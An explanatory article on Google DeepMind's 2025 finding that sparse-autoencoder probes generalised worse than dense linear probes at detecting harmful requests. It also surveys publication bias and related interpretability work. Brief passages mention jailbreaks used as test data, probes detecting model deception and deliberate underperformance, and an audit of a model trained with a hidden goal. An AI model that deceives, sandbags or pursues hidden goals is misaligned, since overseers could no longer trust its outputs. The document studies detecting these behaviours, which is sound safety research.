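# Publishing negative results: Google DeepMind's 2025 findings on sparse autoencoders

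## Negative results, unpublished failures and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how AI models arrive at their outputs, announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE breaks a model's internal activity into parts that, ideally, a person can name. SAEs had just performed worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple method that needs little compute. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the announcement, called this a negative result and published it as informal notes because they did not think the material would make a good paper. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, encourages researchers to share such results when they have analysed them carefully.

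### Negative, null and inconclusive

A negative result is a finding that a predicted benefit did not appear, including when the new method did worse than the old one. A null result is a finding of no detectable difference, so a null result for a predicted improvement is also a negative one. An inconclusive result comes from a test too weak or noisy to distinguish between the hypotheses.

Suppose a company tries out a new spam filter that should catch more spam than its current one. It decides beforehand that a gain of less than 2 percentage points would not repay the cost of switching. It runs both filters on the same messages and works out the gain, together with a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that the data leave plausible. The comparison could end like this:

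| Measured gain | Confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points | −7 to −3 | Negative: the new filter catches less spam |
| 0 points | −1 to +1 | Null: no detectable difference, and any real gain is too small to matter |
| 0 points | −9 to +9 | Inconclusive: the new filter could be much better or much worse |

The measured gain is zero in both of the lower rows. Only the width of the interval differs, which depends largely on how many messages the company tested. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends this procedure to biologists: choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the interval rules it out. Halsey says about half of research papers skip this check and report a non-significant difference as no difference.

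The meaning of "negative" varies between fields. *Conditional equivalence testing*, a proposal for sorting results by their confidence intervals, uses "negative" for the middle row of the table. López-Cano and Garcia-Alamino (2026), in *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery*, call that row "neutral or null" and keep "negative" for findings that go against the hypothesis. Borji (2017), in *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, adds a distinction between a negative result and "no result", which comes from unfinished or faulty work, such as a study without a control condition. Much of the argument for sharing failures depends on that distinction. A negative result counts as well analysed if the method was tested fairly, the baseline (the simpler or established method it had to beat) was strong, and the researchers examined the causes of the failure and stated its limits.

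Many failures never reach print. Dickersin (1990), in *The Existence of Publication Bias and Risk Factors for Its Occurrence*, defines publication bias as the tendency of investigators, reviewers and editors to submit or accept manuscripts according to the direction or strength of the findings. She thinks Theodore Sterling was probably the first to stress the problem, in 1959. He went through a year of articles in four journals and found that 97% of those using significance tests reported an effect. The phrase "file drawer problem" comes from *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979). In the extreme form of the problem, no effect exists, but 5% of studies find one by chance because the usual significance threshold allows that share of false positives. Journals publish those studies and the other 95% stay in file drawers, so readers see only positive results,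 all of them false.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand these internals well enough to predict or control what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the first step in reverse engineering a network as breaking it into simpler parts.

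Most single neurons are poor units for analyzing a language model because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One suggested cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or pattern across many neurons. With 512 neurons, only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so any further concepts must overlap with these and interfere. The interference is tolerable when few concepts are present at once, as is usual in text, where a paragraph about a court ruling is rarely also about DNA.

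An SAE is a small separate network that exploits this sparsity to undo the mixing. The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, works as follows:

1. The researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations. Each recorded list of numbers, $x$, is one input to the SAE.
2. An encoder converts $x$ into a longer list, $c$, whose entries are the strengths of the SAE's latents: $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, which lets a latent be fully off.
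3. A decoder rebuilds the activations from the latents that are on. Each latent $i$ has a direction $f_i$, and the rebuilt version is the weighted sum $\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$.
4. Training adjusts the weights, over very many inputs, to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}_{\text{rebuilding error}} + \underbrace{\alpha \sum_i |c_i|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

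The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, which keeps the SAE faithful to the model. It would be useless alone because there are more latents than numbers in $x$ and, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out, the encoder could memorise its input. The second term penalises every latent in proportion to its strength, which pushes most of them to zero and would push all of them to zero without the first term.

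The number $\alpha$ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the rebuilding error. Suppose one more latent, at strength 0.5, would cut the rebuilding error by 0.25. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the latent adds only 0.05 to the penalty, so using it lowers the total. If $\alpha$ is 1, it adds 0.5, and training turns it off. The SAE could also shrink the penalty without changing $\hat{x}$ by making every $c_i$ tiny and every $f_i$ huge, so Cunningham and colleagues hold the directions $f_i$ at a fixed length. Later designs vary the penalty; the DeepMind team, for instance, has trained SAEs with one that counts the active latents and ignores their strength.

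This formula rewards accuracy and economy but doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hope that the most economical accurate description of the activations will use the model's own concepts. People name the latents afterwards by looking at the text that activates them, and sometimes the name fits very well. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

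### Why so many researchers took it up

Cunningham and colleagues reported in September 2023 that SAE latents were easier to explain than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods such as principal component analysis. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a detailed study of a one-layer model, in which they decomposed its 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. That model was much smaller than commercial models, and it was unclear whether these results would carry over to a model in real use.

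*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) gave fairly convincing evidence that SAEs can find interpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had learned from text alone. Others responded to security flaws in code, to deception and to power-seeking.

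SAEs appealed to people worried about AI safety because a reliable latent for deception would be very useful. An SAE also learns without labels, so it might find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which a detector built for one known concept cannot do. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of latents for deception, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. But further progress looked like a matter of ordinary engineering, because the training loss fell smoothly as they used more computing power. In the 2025 announcement, Smith and colleagues wrote that they and much of their field had put a lot of their energy into SAEs.

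### The missing answer key

Researchers had no direct way to check whether an SAE had found the right concepts in a real language model. In their mathematics, Cunningham and colleagues assume that each list of activations is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" directions. An SAE succeeds if every true direction has a close match in its dictionary. Researchers can check this in a toy model, where they plant the concepts themselves, but nobody knows the true set of directions in a real language model, and Smith and colleagues are unsure that one exists.

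Researchers had no gold standard for judging SAEs, so they used proxies. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single metric to guide their work but found nothing satisfactory; one candidate from information theory did not track how interpretable the latents looked. Instead, they read latents by hand, counted how many were live and how often they fired, measured reconstruction error, and tested on toy models. Templeton and colleagues, who also lacked a gold standard, used the training loss as a proxy.

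A network that copied its input would have no reconstruction error but would explain nothing. Even with a sparsity penalty, the score leaves a lot out. The 34-million-latent SAE accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, yet roughly 65% of its latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

Automated interpretability scores come closer to measuring what people care about. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, SAE latents scored higher than the alternatives, but their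 lead shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last.

These averages can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case: an SAE in which nearly every latent detects one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while the few remaining latents do most of the reconstruction in a way nobody can interpret. The average score would be excellent because the trivial latents outnumber the others, but the SAE would be nearly worthless. Weighting each latent by how often it fires deals with this case but does not supply the missing ground truth.

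To get around this problem, the DeepMind team tested SAEs on a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. The team reasoned that SAEs, if they really capture a model's concepts, should help with some practical task today, or at least come close to the best existing tool. It chose the task of detecting harmful requests.

### Probes, unfamiliar data and AUROC

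The standard baseline for a task like detecting harmful requests is a linear probe. The researcher collects requests labelled harmful or harmless, records the model's activations on each, and fits one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. A probe that can use every dimension is called "dense". Dense probes need labelled examples, and their thousands of weights are hard for a person to interpret.

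A sparse SAE probe applies the same idea to the latents. The researcher passes the activations through an SAE, picks $k$ latents (for example, those whose average activity differs most between the two classes) and fits a classifier on those alone. The classifier uses a single latent when $k = 1$, but even when $k = 20$ a person can read through the list and see what the classifier relies on, provided the latents have clear meanings.

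A fair comparison has to use data beyond the training set. Smith and colleagues explain that a classifier can pick up the true signal, noise (quirks of the particular training examples), or spurious correlations (patterns that hold throughout one source of data but fail elsewhere). Fresh examples from the same source expose a reliance on noise but not on spurious correlations. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. This mistake would show up on a picture of a fish in a river, but not on more anglers' photographs.

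Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing means testing on data that differ in kind from the training data. It matters a lot for detecting harmful requests, because people keep inventing new ways to disguise them. The DeepMind team expected SAEs to have an advantage on OOD data.

The scores in such tests are usually AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, a probe might score two harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones at 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, it ranks all but the 0.4 and 0.6 pair correctly, so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

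## What Google DeepMind tested and found

### The prediction

Smith and colleagues thought that sparse SAE probes might beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data, though not on familiar data. They assumed that "harmful intent" is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE represents each of these with one latent or a small cluster of them. A probe restricted to a handful of latents could then capture the concept and would have little capacity left to fit accidental patterns in the training data. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit many faint patterns of this kind.

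The team wanted a task that had an objective measure of success and mattered to people outside interpretability. Among such tasks, it looked for one where SAEs might have an advantage. Failure on this task is therefore stronger evidence against SAEs than failure on a task picked by a sceptic.

### The test

The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a Google chat model with about 9 billion parameters. Each classifier had to detect harmful user requests, whether or not the model would refuse them. Harmful requests that tricked the model into complying still counted.

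For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The OOD examples came from three other sources:

- a benchmark of prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake
- AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests
- an internal set of chat training data

The team then altered some of the prompts to make the task harder. It added jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model past its refusals, to harmful requests to make them look less harmful. It also put alarming text inside innocent instructions, such as a request only to count the words in the text. A detector that merely reacts to alarming words would do badly on both kinds of prompt. The OOD set used different jailbreaks and innocent instructions from the training set, and where the jailbreaks varied in strength,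 the team used the weaker ones for training. The final dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 OOD examples.

On these data the team compared a dense probe with sparse SAE probes that used 1 to 50 latents. It chose the latents by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and separately by fitting a classifier with a penalty for using many latents. Both methods gave similar results. The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Such a probe can show whether the SAE preserves the information that a detector needs, though nobody would use it in practice.

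Each token in a prompt has its own list of activations, so the team also had to decide which tokens to use. Taking each feature's highest value across the prompt generally worked best, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about the request at that token. This could explain why taking the highest value helped them less than it had helped Anthropic researchers on a biology-related task.

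The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection the team had released earlier. After disappointing first results, the researchers suspected that the training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They had trained the SAEs on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. They therefore trained new SAEs from scratch on real chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used fine-tuning, which was quicker, for the main comparison.

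### The scores

| | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss when the probe reads the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss when it reads the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dense probe made almost no mistakes, even on prompts unlike those in its training data. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped, and the best single latent then came close to the dense probe in some cases. Smith and colleagues show these scores only in plots.

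Probes with several latents did well on familiar data, but the post gives different figures for how many latents they needed. According to its summary, they could fit the training set with about 20 latents ($k \approx 20$). According to its results section, the gap to the dense probe largely closes from $k = 5$ upward, although a small gap generally remains. Both statements might be true, since nearly closing the gap is a weaker result than fitting the training set, but the post does not explain the difference.

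The sparse probes lost accuracy on the out-of-distribution data, but the dense probe did not. Smith and colleagues say they expected the opposite from high-quality SAEs. Fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The probe on the SAE's reconstructions lost very little accuracy on familiar data, but its OOD score fell by 0.048. If the losses in the table are in AUROC, as seems likely, the OOD score fell to about 0.95. The probe then misranked about one in 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. A shortage of latents in the classifier cannot explain this loss, because the probe on the reconstructions could use every dimension. The SAE apparently kept enough information to sort prompts like those in the training set, but dropped something that the probe needed for unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning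 reduced the OOD loss by only about a fifth.

The dense probe's out-of-distribution score was so high that SAEs could at best have tied with it, so the test could reveal a weakness in SAEs but almost no advantage. The team had not planned this and was surprised by how well the dense probe did.

Later work suggests that dense probes are less reliable than this score implies. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four other models and tested them on prompts from an over-refusal benchmark. The probes' AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. They had only 450 training examples, so this was a harder test and not a replication.

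Google DeepMind has since put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. However, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing kinds of probe generalised poorly from short prompts to long ones, so they had to design new kinds. In the 2025 experiment, the team had avoided jailbreaks that added a lot of text because the extra text slowed its work, so the experiment could hardly have revealed this problem.

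### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help the team find faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A classifier could therefore have scored well by treating every question as harmless, but it would have failed on harmful requests phrased as questions. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the main comparison.

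Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. They also point out that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar flaws by looking at the text to which a linear probe responded most strongly. An SAE for one model can also help check data meant for another, because the flaw is in the prompts.

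Cleaning the data helped the dense probe, which would otherwise presumably have learned the same accidental patterns and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the SAE helped clean the data but the resulting improvement counted towards the dense probe's final score.

Probes trained on similar data without this cleaning have failed badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate Alpaca prompts from either of two sets of malicious prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but on two unseen datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, they detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts, depending on the model and the training set. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent, for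 example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as malicious but mostly stopped doing so when the researchers rephrased them, apparently because they had learned how malicious prompts are usually worded.

This comparison probably exaggerates the value of cleaning. The DeepMind team also trained on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts containing alarming text, which Wang and colleagues did not do in this test. Also, AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, so a probe with a high AUROC on new prompts can still have low accuracy if its threshold between harmful and harmless is in the wrong place.

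### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the sparse probes' poor generalisation and suspect that several of them apply.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case, even an SAE whose latents matched the model's concepts exactly would need many latents to detect it. That would be a fundamental problem for SAEs, since people want them to isolate things like harmful intent. The concept might also just be vague and depend on the views of whoever labelled the data, but then it is odd that the dense probe generalised so well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides some evidence that models represent harmfulness compactly. It identifies a single direction for harmfulness, distinct from the one for refusal, and pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat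 harmless instructions as harmful. However, a single direction can still be a blend of many concepts.

Another possibility is that the relevant concepts are simple but the SAE has not learned them cleanly. For example, a latent for violence might miss some kinds of violence and respond to unrelated text. Or the SAE may lack some of the relevant directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has. Better training might fix either problem. The reconstruction scores suggest that missing directions are at least part of the explanation. If all the information were present and only spread over many latents, a dense probe on the reconstruction should have recovered most of it. The post does not give the sparse probes' OOD scores as numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of their gap the missing information explains.

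Finally, the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as meaningful ones. The question-mark latent, for example, had a clear meaning and separated the training data very well, but it had nothing to do with harm. Choosing latents by how well they separate the training data does not filter out such patterns. If this were the main problem, SAEs could still make good probes once the irrelevant latents were removed. Smith and colleagues think they had in effect already done this by cleaning the data. Kantamneni and colleagues, who did remove such latents on other tasks, recovered only a small part of the OOD loss.

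Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide better evidence for choosing components by meaning in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, rather than SAE latents. They trained probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. A language model read examples from both extremes of each of 100 components, described the contrast and rated how well it should carry over to new situations. A probe that used only the 19 best-rated components raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on false reports about insider trading, and from 0.61 to 0.66 on deliberate underperformance. Choosing the components that the original probe relied on most did not produce similar gains. The study covers one model and one training set, but it suggests that the DeepMind team's prediction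 was partly right, in that a few components can generalise better than the full activations if they are selected for their meaning.

Smith and colleagues became less sure of the prediction. They wrote that they were confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data. The researcher Sam Marks shared this doubt in the comments.

### How well analysed was it?

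Most of the post meets the definition of a well-analysed negative result. The team gave SAEs a fair chance by choosing a task it thought would suit them, retraining them when the first results looked poor and trying many values of $k$. The baseline was about as strong as possible. Smith and colleagues also said they would not extrapolate their result to all OOD settings and did not think the probing results alone justified giving SAEs lower priority. The analysis of causes is the weakest part. The reconstruction test narrows the possibilities, but the team ran no experiment that could separate all four explanations.

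The individual findings differ in kind:

| Comparison | Outcome | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| One latent and the dense probe | The latent did much worse, even on training data | Negative |
| Several latents and the dense probe, OOD data | The latents did worse | Negative |
| Reconstructed and original activations, OOD data | The reconstruction cost 0.048, or 0.039 after fine-tuning | Negative |
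| Several latents and the dense probe, familiar data | Both were nearly perfect | Null, or close to it |
| Different ways of training SAEs on chat data | No significant difference | Inconclusive |

The reconstruction result is unlikely to be due to chance. If about half of the 3,850 OOD prompts were harmful and the prompts were independent, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.95 would be less than 0.01. The true margin is wider because many prompts share the same jailbreak, but the gap of 0.048 is large by comparison.

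The team also tried starting from different SAEs, resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data. None of these changes made a significant difference to the probes. Smith and colleagues say that the set-up may be very noisy and that a larger dataset might reveal differences. One variant could therefore be usefully better than the others without the test detecting it. Resetting latents sometimes lowered the automated interpretability scores even though the resulting SAEs still made better probes than the originals, so these scores did not always track probe performance.

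The post's main weakness is that it covers one task on one model. In April 2025, Tillman and Mossing reported in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations in OpenAI's tests, which covered content moderation, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probes worked best with about 1,000 latents, far too many for a person to check easily, so the tests did not measure the benefits of a short, readable list. Still, their result makes it risky to generalise the post's findings from harmful intent to other concepts.

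Outsiders also cannot rebuild the OOD test exactly, because some of the data is internal to Google DeepMind. The write-up is informal, like an earlier progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. This format gets findings out quickly, but a reviewer would probably have asked for a table of the sparse probes' scores and a consistent account of how many latents the probes needed. The published text still contained two reminders to add cross-references.

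## What the result does and does not show about sparse autoencoders

The probing experiment alone did not persuade Smith and colleagues to give SAEs lower priority. They also considered other groups' failures and how few successes they could find. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If SAEs were a large advance, they would by now beat the best simple methods on some useful task, or at least come close.
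2. Fair comparisons have turned up few tasks on which they do.
3. SAEs in their current form are therefore unlikely to transform interpretability, and the field has invested too much in them.

The claim that the field over-invested in SAEs needs a further assumption. Smith and colleagues think the large investment made most sense if SAEs might make everything else in interpretability much easier. A tool that helps only occasionally would justify less investment. They offered this as speculation and wrote only that the field was "somewhat" over-invested.

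The team deprioritised SAE research in favour of other topics, such as models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, but said it might return if it saw a promising direction. It still wanted to use SAEs to explore puzzling model behaviour, and it did not ask others to stop working on them.

The team also advised people who stayed with SAEs to worry less about the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more about known flaws, such as absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays off when a more specific latent covers the case. Matryoshka SAEs, a small change to the training method, had already reduced this problem. Smith and colleagues admitted they found it extremely hard to tell fixable flaws from fundamental ones.

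### Unlearning and steering

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. Their test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left 172 questions for one of the models.

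The researchers set a chosen latent to a fixed negative value whenever it became active. One of these latents responded to text about natural selection. Setting it to zero changed nothing, but setting it to about −20 made the model switch to a wrong answer on a related question, with more than 99% confidence. The model's predictions on ordinary web text barely got worse.

To remove more of the knowledge, Farrell and colleagues changed 10 or more latents at once. The model then lost roughly as much of the knowledge as it did under an established method that fine-tunes its weights, but its accuracy fell more on unrelated questions about subjects such as geography and US history. On web text, the SAE method did less damage than fine-tuning. They concluded that SAEs, or the way they are used, would have to change a lot for this to work. The title of a later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional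 Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), suggests a better outcome for a related method.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering, which here means making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. They also measured how well each method detected the concepts:

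| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but was worse than the SAE latents for steering, so the best simple method depends on the task.

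Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the descriptions must have pointed to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions for the SAEs' poor results, because the descriptions tend to name particular words and miss broader ideas.

Better descriptions do seem to help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. With tags from several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. This comparison probably favours SAEs, because they kept only the best matches between latents and tags, and the tags were often simple topics such as baseball. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original concepts. LoRA might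 have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen reused its AxBench score.

The few successes with clear comparisons to baselines were mostly narrow. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. Smith and colleagues point out that regular expressions are a fairly simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily.

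The failures are less independent than one might assume from the number of papers. Conmy co-wrote both the unlearning paper and the 2025 post, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on the sparse-probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. All these projects, including AxBench, used Gemma models and relied largely on the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a weakness in those SAEs could have hurt all their results.

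### Could a perfect SAE have lost?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, debated the result with Nanda on X and copied the exchange into the comments on the post. He argued that the team had really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split activations into human concepts with nothing missing, he said, sparse probes built on it might not generalise much better than dense ones.

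Another commenter called the linear probe "in some sense the optimal tool" for a known concept, given clean data. SAE latents contain less information than the original activations, so a probe on them starts at a disadvantage. The commenter also suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one used to label the data. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score worse on the benchmark, even though that concept is what interpretability researchers are looking for. A better test might be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

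Nanda replied that he would have been happy with SAEs that did slightly worse than the probe. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks's objection weakens this inference, since sparse probes could do worse than dense probes even with a perfect SAE if harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts. But the objection cannot explain why the dense probe lost accuracy on the SAE's reconstructions of unfamiliar prompts, because Marks's hypothetical SAE loses no information. That drop in accuracy counts against these SAEs even if sparse probes were never likely to beat dense ones.

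Marks thought it would be fairer to let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They removed the gender-related latents without needing labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he had thought.

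He also argued that many of the failures should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. A linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so he does not count it as an interpretability method. If a probe outperforms an SAE, the task probably did not need interpretability. Flaws such as poor reconstruction, by contrast, are specific to SAEs. Conmy agreed with most of this and had largely moved away from mechanistic interpretability, but he still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort spent on them. Nanda answered that people who justify SAEs on practical grounds need them to work on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent.

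How much the result should change someone's view of SAEs depends on what they had hoped SAEs would do. Some researchers saw them as a step towards "enumerative safety", which would require a complete and accurate account of what a model represents. Marks agreed that these researchers should probably change their minds a lot. He himself had treated SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely related to how the model works, and he thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, even a vague version of it should already be useful.

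### Known and unknown concepts

In the tests of probing, unlearning and steering, researchers first chose a concept and then tried to detect, remove or add it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better at finding out which concepts matter. For example, researchers have used them to look for concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline. They have also used closely related methods to see what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

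In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said SAEs were "pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the team roughly knew which concept it wanted.

This distinction fits most of the evidence, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, and the claim that SAEs are useful for discovery has been tested less strictly. The right baselines for discovery are methods such as reading the data or asking a language model for ideas. One commenter on the 2025 post thought it unclear whether SAEs beat such methods, some of which are cheaper and don't need access to a model's internals.

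The best-known success has this problem. Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams compete to find it. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a team with an SAE had won by a wide margin. But Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) points out that a few documents in the training data revealed the goal, so a good search tool could also find it. Marks says that searching the data by meaning proved a good baseline. With only a few teams, it is also hard to separate the effect of the SAE from the skill of the players.

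The distinction also leaves out concepts that people can name but cannot easily collect good examples of. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in these cases, and only about 35% in discovering unexpected problems. For instance, it might be difficult to tell whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks its user believes, because the two are so often the same. Another commenter doubted that such problems would be common in practice if developers worked hard on their data.

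A commercial use of SAEs fits this description fairly well. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a project to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The researchers did not want to train on customers' private data, so they trained probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE probes generalized better to the real messages than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed them. This is a counterexample to the DeepMind result, since the concept was known and the test data differed from the training data.

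SAEs did not win every comparison, however. A smaller fine-tuned model matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat them when partial matches counted. SAE probes also had no advantage in a test on English-only data. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differed from DeepMind's:

- The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger.
- Many of the messages were in Japanese, which the underlying model did not officially support.
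- The probes classified single tokens, while DeepMind's classified whole prompts.
- The SAE had only 8 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, where earlier studies mostly used 32 times as many.

Goodfire's SAE probes also held up better when some training labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had likewise found an advantage for SAEs mainly when labels were very unreliable. Label quality may therefore matter more than whether someone can name the concept in advance.

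### Near-random SAEs

An SAE may be useful without having found the concepts that the model itself uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations whose true components they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, with 3,200 latents and a matching level of sparsity.

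In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four kinds of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which limits each input to a fixed number of active latents, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered 3. Such large differences between designs suggest that at least part of the problem can be fixed.

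Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions whose latent directions had to stay near random starting points. The two kinds scored almost the same:

| Test | Normal SAEs | Near-random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes that use one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
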